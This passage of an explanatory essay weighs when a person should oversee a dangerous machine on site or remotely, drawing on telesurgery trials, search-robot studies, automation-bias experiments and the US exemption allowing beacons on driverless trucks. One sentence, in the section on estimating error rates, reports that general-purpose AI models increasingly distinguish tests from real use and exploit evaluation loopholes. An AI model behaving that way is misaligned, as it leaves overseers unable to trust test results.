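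To apply the test, courts need reliable records of what the machine detected, what it displayed and when it gave a warning, and the manufacturer usually holds them. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla said it could not find key crash data in the Miami case, and that a specialist working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. A driver or technician facing charges may not be able to afford such an expert, so a right to see the machine's records could matter as much to them as any immunity.

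## Keeping authority while moving the person away

The argument that human control endangers the person in control holds only if nobody could check the machine equally well from a safe distance. That depends partly on what control requires. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) take "meaningful human control", an idea from debates over autonomous weapons, to mean that people can understand a machine's decisions, intervene effectively and answer for the outcome, even if they do not operate it constantly. An overseer could do all of this from another building, but someone relying on cameras and a radio link may understand less and react later than someone on the spot.

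### Four ways to control a machine remotely

A remote overseer can steer the machine directly, approve each step, let it act but keep the power to stop it, or set limits beforehand at which it must stop and wait.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How fast the person must respond | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct steering | The person, for every movement | Continuously, often within a second | The machine is stranded unless it can return by itself |
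| Approving each step | The person, for each step; the machine works out the movements | At their own pace, because the machine waits | The machine finishes the approved step and waits |
| Power to stop | The machine, unless the person intervenes | Before a mistake does its damage | The machine may carry on with nobody able to stop it |
| Limits set beforehand | People set the limits; the machine decides within them | Hours or days later, if halting is safe | The machine continues within its limits and halts when it reaches them |

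A lost link is most dangerous when safety depends on a stop button. Designers can reduce this danger by having the controls send a regular signal and the machine stop if the signal ceases.

Direct steering ties the operator most closely to the machine and sometimes exposes them to the hazard. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports that after the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, plant workers with little training wore protective suits and steered robots for hours while their radiation alarms went off. The robots had some autonomous functions, but the people in charge did not trust those functions enough to use them.

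### What distance takes away

An officer who walks into an illegal drug laboratory may smell a leaking solvent at the door, while a robot detects only what its sensors measure. But smelling the solvent exposes the officer to vapor that may be poisonous.

Cameras also narrow the field of view and make size hard to judge. Someone standing in front of a gap can see whether a robot will fit through it, but on a screen the gap may have nothing of known size beside it. Dust and poor light make this worse. Chiou and colleagues recall that robot operators at the World Trade Center in 2001 made mistakes while working with little sensor information and too little sleep.

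Touch is difficult to send over a distance. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* explains that delay makes what surgeons see and feel lag behind their hand movements. In one test over 300 km, on artificial body parts, commands took 18 milliseconds to arrive but the video took 350, and the surgeon found the 3D view inadequate. Engineers can restore some of the sense of touch. *Haptic Feedback Reduces Telesurgery Operators’ Reaction Times Compared to Conventional Stimulation* reports that remote operators reacted faster to signals they could feel.

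The harm from a delay depends on how fast the machine is moving. With a delay of 167 ms, a surgical instrument moving at 1 centimetre per second travels less than 2 millimetres before the surgeon sees the result. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 17 centimetres, and a car at 130 km/h travels 6 metres. Operators can compensate by slowing down, but this is easier when inspecting a tank than when driving on a motorway.

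### Long-distance surgery

Surgeons have tested remote control in delicate operations. In 2001 a surgeon in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with a delay of 155 ms, according to *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery*. Few surgeons operated remotely over the next two decades, but faster networks and cheaper robots have since revived interest.

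The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in China, reported in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 72 patients who needed a prostate or part of a kidney removed to a surgeon either in another city or in the same hospital. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues, 2025) describes similar operations on patients in Kuwait by a surgeon in Shanghai. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a link between two hospitals in São Paulo over an ordinary hospital network.

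| Study | Distance | Average delay | Remote operations | Times a local surgeon took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifon and colleagues | 5 km | 12 ms | 5 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 ms | 32 | 0 |
| Aldousari and colleagues | About 7,000 km | 167 ms | 5 | 0 |

In the Chinese trial, all 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. This makes it very unlikely that the success rate of remote surgery is more than 10 percentage points below that of local surgery, the margin the team had chosen in advance. But 32 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 percent. The surgeons had each done more than 500 robotic operations, and they used dedicated lines. Staff of the robot's manufacturer helped write up the trial.

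These delays fall within the limits researchers consider workable. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, conclude from simulator and animal studies that delays under 200 ms are ideal, delays of 200 to 320 ms may be manageable, and precision drops sharply at 500 to 700 ms. They think the evidence does not yet justify the enthusiasm for telesurgery.

Distance is only one source of delay. *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* reports an average delay of 429 ms for a robot that operates inside the eye, with almost no difference between sites 3 km and 600 km away. Most of that delay must have come from the robot and the video processing. Still, 26 of the 27 procedures succeeded at the first attempt, so the limits may be less strict for small, slow movements. Wang and colleagues' figures cover only the network, so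 their surgeons' total delay was longer than the table shows.

Distance mattered much more between Shanghai and Kuwait. The indirect route made the round trip about 28,000 km. Light travels at roughly 200,000 km a second in glass fibre, so the journey alone took about 140 ms of the 167 ms delay. Better electronics could remove little of the delay, but a more direct route would help.

In São Paulo, the long-distance network never failed, but a cable came loose in the patient's hospital near the end of a prostate operation and disconnected the surgeon's console from the robot. A surgeon at the bedside took over and finished the last ten minutes without complications. A cable also caused the only failure among the local operations in the Chinese trial. A piece of equipment had crushed it before the patient was anaesthetised.

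All three teams kept a qualified surgeon with the patient. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) reports that a team in Florida did the same on 25 October 2026, in the first such operation between two American hospitals, 35 miles apart. These operations show that a surgeon can decide and cut from far away, but not that everyone can leave the room. They were meant to bring expert surgeons to more patients, not to protect staff. If a patient had a dangerous infection, the surgeon at the bedside would still be exposed.

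### Search robots with and without an operator

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, measured what a remote operator adds when robots can already work alone. They studied 16 search missions modelled on a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which robots look for survivors (played by mannequins) and objects such as ropes and drills. Four were earlier runs in caves. The other 12 were a controlled comparison at a test site in Brisbane, where two expert operators each supervised three or four robots from a cabin for half an hour at a time. The operator could redirect or steer the robots in half of these 12 missions, while the robots chose their own routes in the rest.

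The robots found 90 of 96 items with an operator's help and 81 without it. They also covered about 11 percent more ground with an operator. Most of the difference in finds came from one pair of missions on the same course, where the robots found 14 items with the operator and 7 alone. The robots had trouble with a narrow gap that the operator had got them past. On another course, the robots alone found all 16 items four minutes sooner than they did with an operator.

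Even the "autonomous" robots had human help. Their detectors raised so many false alarms that an operator had to confirm every find, and a safety observer followed each robot on foot with an emergency stop. Observers dealt with two safety incidents in the missions with an operator and three in those without, far too few to show that either arrangement was safer. The result also depends on two men with about 100 missions' experience each, so a novice might help less or even hinder the work.

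Intervening can do harm. One operator recalled a cave run in which the operators took over because they did not trust the software, and rolled the robots over and damaged them. Another wondered whether he had intervened more one day because he was in a bad mood. After watching the robots work on their own, both said they would intervene less often.

### Police officers in a mock drug laboratory

People who face the hazard may want more direct control. In *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders*, Meijer, Kemmeren and colleagues (2024) tested a four-legged robot with four Dutch police officers who dismantle illegal drug laboratories. Mistakes in these laboratories have caused severe injuries. The robot explored and mapped a mock laboratory by itself, and its software could hand control to the operator when it detected a person or a chemical container. The officers then used a headset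 and hand controller to have the robot put a bottle of pretend poison into a waste box.

The officers liked being able to change how much the robot did by itself. However, they found "autonomy first, teleoperation second" a big step from how they use robots now. They were more comfortable steering the robot themselves and letting it take over the dull parts, such as driving back to the entrance.

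This preference is reasonable for people who had received five minutes' instruction, whereas the search operators had years to learn when to trust their robots. The study did not compare results under the two arrangements, so the preference is weak evidence about which is safer. The officers also controlled the robot from the same room, so they never had to rely on it from a police van down the street.

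### How autonomy can strengthen human control

Giving a machine more freedom in routine steps can improve a person's control over the dangerous ones. Suppose a robot's inspection of a laboratory involves 100 ordinary movements and two dangerous steps, such as lifting a container. An operator who spent ten seconds approving each of the 102 steps would need 17 minutes, nearly all of it for movements that hardly matter. If the robot made the ordinary movements by itself, the operator could spend more than eight of those minutes on each dangerous step.

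The search missions support this. Operators took an average of 103 seconds to look at a possible find and another 101 to submit it when they were also directing the robots, compared with 68 and 31 seconds when they only had to confirm finds. They also rated the work as less demanding when they only confirmed finds. Nobody had told them to report finds as fast as possible, so the times may exaggerate the difference, but they suggest that directing the robots takes some of the operator's attention away from checking finds.

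Chiou and colleagues found similar benefits from sharing the driving. In their experiments, operators who could switch between steering a robot and letting it drive itself did better than those who had to steer throughout. In a simulation, letting the software switch as well improved performance further and made it easier for operators to do a second task. With a real robot, though, the operator and the software sometimes competed for control. The operator's commands should take priority near a hazard, because such a conflict could interfere with backing the robot away from a chemical spill.

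Autonomy also protects people when a robot loses its radio link, as could happen in bomb disposal. The robot in the Dutch test could drive itself back into radio range. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) notes that communication is especially difficult underground, where there is also no satellite navigation. Suppose a robot loses its link on 5 of every 100 jobs. If it can only be steered, someone may have to fetch it on all five. If it can return by itself nine times out of ten, someone would have to go in only once every 200 jobs.

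### When rare interventions leave the operator unprepared

The better a machine handles routine work, the less its operator practises, as Bainbridge warned of industrial plants. In the search missions, operators steered directly for about two minutes on average. At one mission a month, an operator would get less than half an hour of steering practice a year, and would mostly need the skill in narrow gaps or on rough ground where the software had failed.

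Operators may also lose track of what is happening. One search operator realised only near the end of a mission that a whole section of the course was unexplored. Another received no alert when a motor failed, and had to notice that the robot had stopped moving. Operators did not always understand why the robots went where they did, even when the results were good.

Steering first, as the police officers preferred, keeps them in practice and aware of their surroundings. A team could get much of the same benefit by steering on some easy jobs and rehearsing lost links and blocked routes in training. When the machine needs a decision, it could also show where it is, what it has already tried and how long the operator has to decide. This would help most when the machine works alone until it reaches its limits, because the operator may have been doing something else for hours.

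### When a machine can stop and wait

Halting a machine until a person can respond makes sense if less harm is expected during the wait than from letting the machine continue without the person's decision. This depends on the situation and on how long the person needs to respond.

A crawler on the wall of a ship's empty tank can stop and wait all night, like a parked car, if it can hold on without power. An engineer can study its pictures the next morning and tell it to carry on. But if it is stuck, someone may have to climb in to fetch it, so the designers should make it return to the hatch before its battery runs low. A stop can also be dangerous because of where or how it happens, as when a car halts in a motorway lane. A drone cannot hover for long, and a robot holding a bottle of acid should put it down before switching off its arm.

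A bomb's timer keeps running when the team halts its robot. If everyone has left the area, the team's best option may still be to wait and accept damage to buildings. Waiting is much harder to justify if someone is trapped beside the device.

A bleeding patient leaves even less time. An adult has roughly five litres of blood, so a patient who lost half a litre a minute would lose a life-threatening two litres in four minutes. The surgeons in Kuwait therefore planned for the local surgeon to take over if the delay stayed above 300 ms for more than five minutes, or without that wait if there was a complication, a lost picture or a fault in the robot. In the first operation the delay exceeded 300 ms a few times, for a second or two, and nobody had to intervene. A programme in Brazil, described in *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*,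 set a stricter limit of 200 ms, which neither of its two operations reached.

### When a person still has to go in

A person needs to enter the danger area if remote equipment cannot do or detect something essential, if waiting for better equipment would cause serious harm, and if the person could realistically do better on the spot. If any of these conditions is not met, the case for going in is weak. A robot's sensors may fail to identify an unlabelled container in an empty drug laboratory, but the police can usually seal the building and bring a different sensor. All three conditions may be met when someone is trapped beside a bomb that the robot cannot reach.

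Sometimes a person must be on site before anything goes wrong, because they could not arrive in time afterwards. If a patient could die within four minutes of a failure, a backup surgeon an hour away would arrive too late. A bomb disposal team can usually keep its backup behind cover, since a stranded robot seldom creates an emergency by itself. For each job, planners need to compare how long a failure could safely last with how long a person would take to reach the scene and understand it. If the person would take too long, planners have to station someone nearby, design the machine so that it can stay safely stopped for longer, or decide not to do the job remotely.

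## When a human check is worth the danger to the checker

Planners who station a person beside a dangerous machine expect that person to prevent some of its mistakes. The person may also make mistakes of their own, and may die there. Whether the check saves lives overall depends on five quantities, each measured per task:

- *p*, the chance that the machine, working alone, makes a harmful error
- *H*, the expected number of deaths among other people if it does
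- *c*, the chance that the person prevents such an error
- *f*, the chance that the person causes a harmful error that the machine would not have made
- *e*, the chance that the job kills the person

A machine working alone causes *p* × *H* deaths per task on average. The person prevents a share *c* of them, but their own errors cost *f* × *H* lives and their exposure costs *e*. If every life counts equally, which is open to dispute when one person takes the risk for others, a person on the spot is worth having when

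*p* × *c* × *H* > *e* + *f* × *H*

The formula treats the person's errors and the machine's as equally deadly. It also counts only deaths, although planners could include injuries by counting each one as, for example, a tenth of a death.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot opens suspicious packages in a hospital whose patients are too ill to move. All the figures here are invented. The robot makes a harmful error in 2 percent of tasks (*p* = 0.02), and half of those errors kill one patient (*H* = 0.5). A technician beside the robot prevents 60 percent of its errors (*c* = 0.6) but causes a new error in 0.4 percent of tasks (*f* = 0.004) and has a 0.3 percent chance of dying per task (*e* = 0.003).

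The benefit is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.006 lives saved per task, and the harm is 0.003 + 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.005 lives lost per task. The technician therefore saves a net one life per 1,000 tasks.

Now suppose the technician watches on a screen behind a blast wall. The cameras show less than a person in the room would see, so *c* falls to 0.5, but *e* falls to 0.0001. The benefit drops to 0.005 and the harm to 0.0021. The remote technician saves a net 2.9 lives per 1,000 tasks, nearly three times as many, despite catching fewer errors.

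| Arrangement (invented figures) | Patients' deaths per 1,000 tasks | Technicians' deaths per 1,000 tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Technician beside the robot | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Technician behind the wall | 7 | 0.1 | 7.1 |

Patients are safest with the technician in the room, but that arrangement saves one more patient than remote oversight and harms 2.9 more technicians. A planner who compared it only with leaving the robot unsupervised would approve it and miss the better choice, remote oversight. With these figures, keeping the technician in the room would be better than remote oversight only if the remote technician caught fewer than 31 percent of errors, or if the robot made harmful errors in more than 5.8 percent of tasks.

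A limit on individual risk could also rule out having a person there, even where that would save lives overall. A single task would expose the technician to three times the risk that HSE usually allows a worker in a year.

### Better machines and fewer bystanders

As the robot improves, the technician has fewer errors to catch but is in as much danger as before. A check does more harm than good once the robot's error rate falls below (*e* + *f* × *H*) ÷ (*c* × *H*). For the technician in the room, that threshold is 0.005 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7 percent. A modest improvement in the robot's error rate, from 2 percent to 1.6 percent, would therefore make the technician's presence cause more deaths than it prevented.

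Remote oversight prevents more deaths than it causes when the error rate is above about 0.84 percent. The technician's own mistakes account for 2 of the 2.1 deaths that it causes per 1,000 tasks. Engineers might reduce these mistakes by letting the technician stop the robot but not steer it, provided that stopping is safe. If this cut *f* to 0.001, remote oversight would prevent more deaths than it causes at any error rate above 0.24 percent.

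The number of people within reach of the hazard matters just as much. The technician's presence is worthwhile only if *H* is greater than *e* ÷ (*p* × *c* − *f*), which is 0.375 here. If *p* × *c* is smaller than *f*, the technician causes more errors than they prevent, and the check is not worthwhile however many lives are at stake.

Suppose the package is in an office instead, and the police have emptied the building. *H* may then be about 0.001 rather than zero, because somebody could have slipped past the cordon. A technician in the room would save about 0.008 bystanders per 1,000 tasks and still have the same chance of dying, so 375 technicians would die for each bystander saved.

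In an empty building, the technician protects only property or evidence. With the figures above, a technician in the room prevents 8 harmful errors per 1,000 tasks. If the employer valued preventing a death at $10 million (another invented figure), the technician's exposure would cost $30,000 per task, and an error would have to destroy at least $3.75 million of property to justify it. For the technician behind the wall, that threshold is about $170,000.

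The value of evidence is harder to measure. An intact bomb may lead the police to its maker and prevent another attack, in which case *H* should include the people that attack would have harmed. Investigators would have to estimate how often an intact device leads to an arrest that fragments and camera footage would not. If they cannot point to past cases, preserving evidence is a weak reason to send someone in.

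### How often people catch machine errors

The result in the hospital depends heavily on *c*. If the technician in the room caught 50 percent of errors instead of 60, or if *f* were 0.006 instead of 0.004, the benefit would equal the harm. Remote oversight is much less sensitive to *c*, because it is worthwhile as long as the technician catches at least 21 percent of errors.

According to Gaube and colleagues, catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. *c* is therefore the product of several probabilities. A technician who notices 80 percent of errors, rightly decides to intervene in 90 percent of those cases, and acts effectively in 85 percent of those interventions prevents about 61 percent of errors. A better camera improves only the 80 percent figure, while a faster stop button improves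 only the 85 percent figure.

Experiments have produced very different values of *c*. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly around a test track. After about half an hour, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary object, and the car did not brake. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 percent, hit the object even though they were looking at it, and the researchers concluded that they had expected the car to react. For an obstacle in plain view in good conditions, *c* was therefore about 0.72.

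Radiologists did much worse in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). The researchers told 27 radiologists that AI was suggesting a category for each breast scan, from clearly normal to highly suspicious. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves, and in the main part of the experiment they made 12 of the 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
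|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The last column is an estimate of *c*, and even the most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors. The middle column gives an idea of *f*, because radiologists replaced about a fifth of the correct suggestions with wrong answers. In every 100 scans, the very experienced group would correct about 14 wrong suggestions and wrongly change 12 correct ones. The inexperienced group would correct 6 and wrongly change 14, so patients would get more accurate categories if these radiologists accepted every suggestion.

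The harm is smaller than these figures suggest, since choosing a neighbouring category often doesn't change a patient's treatment. But they show that *f* can be as large as the benefit of checking. Many discussions of oversight cover only how many errors people catch.

Other research suggests that the balance depends on who is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to reduce accuracy when the AI was better. This counts against human oversight of very capable machines, though in most of these experiments people were making decisions with AI advice, not guarding against rare and dangerous failures.

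Training does not reliably solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had completed a course on AI to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group received sound advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85 percent on average and the second 73 percent. Because the errors affected only half of the second group's cases, the loss in those cases was probably about twice as large as the averages suggest.

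How an employer organises checking also affects *c*. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Requiring people to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, and paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. A bomb squad that made its technicians write a long report after every intervention could therefore expect them to intervene less often, even when intervention was necessary.

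Mitchell and colleagues point to another cause of over-reliance. People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A technician could avoid this by studying the X-ray of a package before looking at the robot's plan. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers and slowing them down at important moments. Both measures take time, and rotation may also give each overseer less practice.

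### Estimating the numbers for a real job

Laboratory figures may be too optimistic for a job in which errors are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. People checking machines may likewise miss more errors when errors are rare. If so, *c* falls as machines improve, and a dangerous check stops being worthwhile sooner than the formula predicts with a fixed *c*. In the hospital, having a person present would still be worth the danger at an error rate of 1.8 percent if *c* stayed at 0.6, but not if *c* fell to 0.55.

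People and machines may also fail for the same reasons. Darkness that hides a wire from a robot's camera may hide it from the technician too. Experimenters usually plant errors that an attentive person could recognise, but a real machine may fail most often in cases that are hardest for everyone.

An employer could measure *c* by planting errors in exercises, as airport security agencies do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. But this requires many trials. If technicians caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 50 to 70 percent, and in the hospital example, being present is no longer worth the danger at 50 percent. *f* is even harder to measure because the errors are rare. Four mistakes in 1,000 tasks would be consistent with a true rate of 1 to 10 per 1,000.

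Even *p* can be uncertain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that general-purpose AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A machine controlled by such a model might make more errors at work than it did in testing, which would strengthen the case for a check. A robot with simpler software would not have this problem, though a tidy test site could still make it look more reliable than it is.

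With this much uncertainty, planners should calculate the result for a range of plausible values. Remote oversight in the hospital remains worthwhile across most of the range, so a planner could approve it on rough estimates. Having a technician on site saves lives only if several uncertain numbers are favorable, and a technician should not have to take a 3 in 1,000 risk of death on that basis when a remote option exists.

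### Learning, accountability and rare catastrophes

Overseers can also discover faults that engineers then repair. Suppose that overseers found a fault during 1,000 supervised tasks in the hospital, and that repairing it lowered the robot's error rate from 2 percent to 1.9 percent over the next 100,000 tasks. The repair would prevent 100 errors and 50 deaths, compared with three technician deaths expected during the supervised tasks.

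This is a good argument for supervising a new machine, but usually not for standing next to it, because someone behind the wall could probably find the same fault in recordings. Being next to the machine helps only with faults that remote observers would miss. People find fewer of these over time, so an employer who relies on this argument should set a date for reviewing it. Human feedback can also make a machine worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers train AI on the responses of overseers whose judgement has already declined. If a tired technician approves bad plans, the robot may learn to produce more of them.

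Accountability is also valuable, because victims and their families want someone to explain what happened and put it right. A technician who makes the decision from behind the wall can still answer for it, and is more likely to be alive to give evidence.

A rare catastrophe is harder to deal with. Suppose that once in 100,000 tasks the robot would make an error that killed 1,000 people. This adds 10 expected deaths per 1,000 tasks, as many as all its ordinary errors cause. If the technicians caught these errors as often as the others, and never caused one, having them present would save 7 lives per 1,000 tasks and remote oversight would save 7.9. If the catastrophe were twice as likely, having them present would become slightly better.

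Nobody could tell from experience whether the true chance was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 50,000, yet the choice between the two arrangements depends on it. A planner could justify almost any exposure by imagining a large enough disaster. Before counting a disaster as a reason to have the technician present, the planner should at least be able to describe how it would happen, how the technician would stop it, and why the technician could not do so from behind the wall. The planner should also consider whether the technician could cause it.

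### Warning triangles around a stopped truck

American regulators recently had to make a similar comparison for truck drivers. A driver who stops on a highway or its shoulder, other than for ordinary traffic, must switch on the hazard lights and set out warning devices within ten minutes. According to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's notice *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), these must be three reflective triangles or at least six flares. The driver must adjust their positions near a curve or the crest of a hill.

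The rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles. This isn't human oversight, because the driver does not approve or stop anything the truck does, but the driver still accepts danger to protect other people. On a divided highway, the farthest triangle stands 200 feet behind the truck, so the driver has to walk beside fast traffic to place the triangles and again to collect them. The triangles may also protect the driver, who could die if another truck ran into the back of the trailer.

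A truck with nobody on board cannot set out warning triangles. In 2023 the self-driving companies Waymo and Aurora asked for permission to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead. They wanted the permission to cover every company with level 4 trucks, which need no human fallback.

FMCSA may grant an exemption only if safety is likely to be at least as good as without one. It refused the companies' request in December 2024. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) explains that they had described the lights too vaguely. They had asked to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness", which the agency would have had difficulty monitoring, and they wanted the exemption to cover unnamed companies nationwide.

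In its refusal, FMCSA also criticised the companies' two studies. In the first, which Waymo sponsored, 48 people drove past a stopped truck on a test track in Virginia. At a curve in daylight, all 12 drivers who encountered triangles detected and recognised the truck, but only 9 of the 12 who encountered beacons did. FMCSA gave this result considerable weight, since a lamp fixed to the cab is most likely to be out of sight at a curve. With so few drivers, though, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five even if the two devices worked equally well.

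In the second study, Aurora recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded to a truck parked beside a Texas motorway. Overall, slightly more responded to beacons than to triangles, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. The beacons ran for only about 64 minutes in total. Neither study included a truck with no warning device, so nobody could tell whether drivers reacted to the device or just to the truck. In both studies a person apparently switched on the beacons, so neither showed whether a self-driving truck would do so correctly.

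The danger to drivers came up in the refusal but did not affect the result. The Institute for Safer Trucking had told FMCSA that placing triangles puts drivers at "significant risk", and the agency agreed that letting drivers stay in the cab was promising. But it had no data showing that beacons would be as safe on trucks with human drivers, and the companies had not asked for an exemption for those trucks. In the formula's terms, the agency knew that *e* was above zero but had no estimate of it.

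#### The waivers and the exemption

Aurora challenged the refusal in court in January 2025. It announced it would drop the case after FMCSA granted it a three-month waiver that October, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. The waiver was renewable as long as Aurora followed its terms and the agency found no safety problem. FMCSA issued further waivers, the last of which ran until 9 October 2026. They also covered other companies that notified the agency, as Kodiak Robotics did. Companies had to report any crash while the beacons were on or should have been on.

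In 2026 Aurora applied for a five-year exemption. This time it specified lamps that meet an engineering standard for brightness, mounted high on each side of the cab. It resubmitted the same two studies, along with its record from the first waiver, under which 34 trucks had covered more than 500,000 miles. The beacons had been on for nearly 10 hours without a fault, and no vehicle had hit a stopped truck that was using them. By April, FMCSA had received no reports of crashes from any company operating under the waivers.

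Land Line's *Driverless truck fleets could expand with FMCSA exemption* (2026) reports that hundreds of truck drivers objected to the application at the urging of OOIDA, which represents small trucking businesses. One driver, Michael Eaton, argued that triangles matter more for warning drivers well before they reach the truck than for being visible. At 70 mph, a car reaches a triangle 200 feet behind the trailer about two and a half seconds before it reaches a lamp on the cab. A bright lamp could make up for this on a straight road, where drivers can see it from much farther away, but not beyond the crest of a hill, so Eaton's objection is strongest there.

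FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) reports that other companies may use it if they notify the agency and show that they meet the conditions. The beacons must have backup power and start flashing within five minutes of a stop. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Companies must report every year and within five days of certain crashes. The agency concluded that under these conditions the beacons would be at least as safe as triangles, and noted that nobody would have to walk into traffic to set them up.

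The new conditions address several of the 2024 objections. FMCSA now knows which lamps are in use and who is using them, and it will hear about crashes. The waivers also gave it experience with beacons on self-driving trucks. But the evidence about curves and hills had improved much less, and critics raised those concerns again in 2026. The agency's decision is easier to defend as a monitored trial than as a finding that the two devices are equally safe.

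#### What ten hours without a crash can prove

The distance Aurora's trucks covered is weak evidence about the beacons, which matter only when a truck has stopped. The trucks were stopped for 10 hours without a crash, so we can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3 crashes per hour. If an average stop lasted half an hour (an invented figure), a rate near that limit would mean a crash at about one stop in seven.

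The formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence would be enough. Without an exemption, someone would have to ride in each truck to set out the triangles. In the United States, roughly one person in a large truck dies for every 300 million miles these trucks travel. If self-driving trucks were equally dangerous to ride in, the rider would have about a 1 in 600 chance of being killed over 500,000 miles. Aurora's trucks used their beacons for 10 hours over that distance. To make up for the danger to the rider, the triangles would have to save one more life than beacons for every 6,000 hours that trucks spent stopped, before counting the danger of the walk.

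Ruling out a rate of one fatal crash per 6,000 hours would take about 18,000 hours without a fatal crash. If the trucks kept stopping as often as they did under the first waiver, a fleet of 200 would need more than 75 years to accumulate those hours. Aurora expects to have more than 200 trucks by the end of 2026 and perhaps thousands within five years. A fleet of 3,000 would need about five years, the length of the exemption. Even then, FMCSA would need to know how often vehicles hit stopped trucks that have triangles out.

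Studying how passing drivers behave would be much quicker, because thousands pass a stopped truck for every one that hits it. Aurora's Texas study did this, but a better version would include sharp curves, bad weather and a truck with no warning device. Researchers could then measure how far from the truck drivers brake or change lanes in each case.

The exemption does not cover drivers of ordinary trucks, who still have to walk along the road with their triangles. Aurora had suggested that FMCSA consider including them. These drivers could switch on the same lamps from the cab, without any automation, and avoid a danger that no one aboard the self-driving trucks faced.

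## Who may be asked to bear the danger

The break-even calculation gives equal weight to a technician's death and a patient's death, so a job that killed ten technicians and saved eleven patients would pass, even if the technicians had no choice and gained nothing from it. Whether an employer may ask someone to take such a risk is a separate question. Philosophers have debated it in work on armed drones and on when benefits to many people can justify a serious harm to one.

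### The principle of unnecessary risk

In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armed forces fighting a just war have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft instead of crewed ones. He based this on a "principle of unnecessary risk", which Olsthoorn quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022). The argument can be adapted to dangerous civilian work as follows.

1. An employer orders someone to do a task that is worth doing.
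2. Other things being equal, the employer must choose a method that does not expose that person to a needless risk of death.
3. A robot could do the dangerous step with less risk to that person.
4. Sending the robot would not sacrifice anything important that the person could achieve.

Therefore, the employer must send the robot.

Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, sets out Strawser's argument in a similar form and finds the principle hard to dispute. He says it would be wrong for a police department to send a person to defuse a bomb when it could send a robot. The argument's other premises can fail. If the task is not worth doing, the employer should not send anyone. A robot may also create new dangerous work, such as clearing jams, or do the job worse, as Humphrey expected of the robot in London.

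Most of the dispute is about what "needless" and "other things being equal" mean. In Strawser's wording, a commander may expose someone to danger if doing so helps achieve the goal in a way that safer methods cannot. Taken literally, that would allow a huge risk for a tiny gain. Olsthoorn describes the Kaiten, a torpedo that Japanese volunteers steered to their deaths in the Second World War for a minimal increase in accuracy. If no safer weapon offered that increase, the pilots' deaths were not needless in this literal sense, whatever one thinks of the goal.

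Strawser's rule for drones is stricter. It requires them whenever they can replace crewed aircraft "without a significant loss of capability", so a small loss does not justify risking a pilot. In the hospital example, a technician beside the robot caught 60 percent of its errors and a technician behind a blast wall caught 50 percent. The other rule, read literally, seems to permit sending the technician in, because that achieves something extra. Under Strawser's rule, the planner has to decide whether ten percentage points are significant. The break-even result suggests they are not, since being in the room killed 2.9 more technicians for each extra patient it saved.

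"Other things being equal" allows for competing considerations, most obviously cost, but also regulation. The principle does not specify how much an employer must spend on a robot. As a rough guide, British law requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a regulation forbids the robot to act alone, the employer cannot lawfully choose the safer method, and the duty to avoid needless risk then falls mainly on whoever wrote the regulation.

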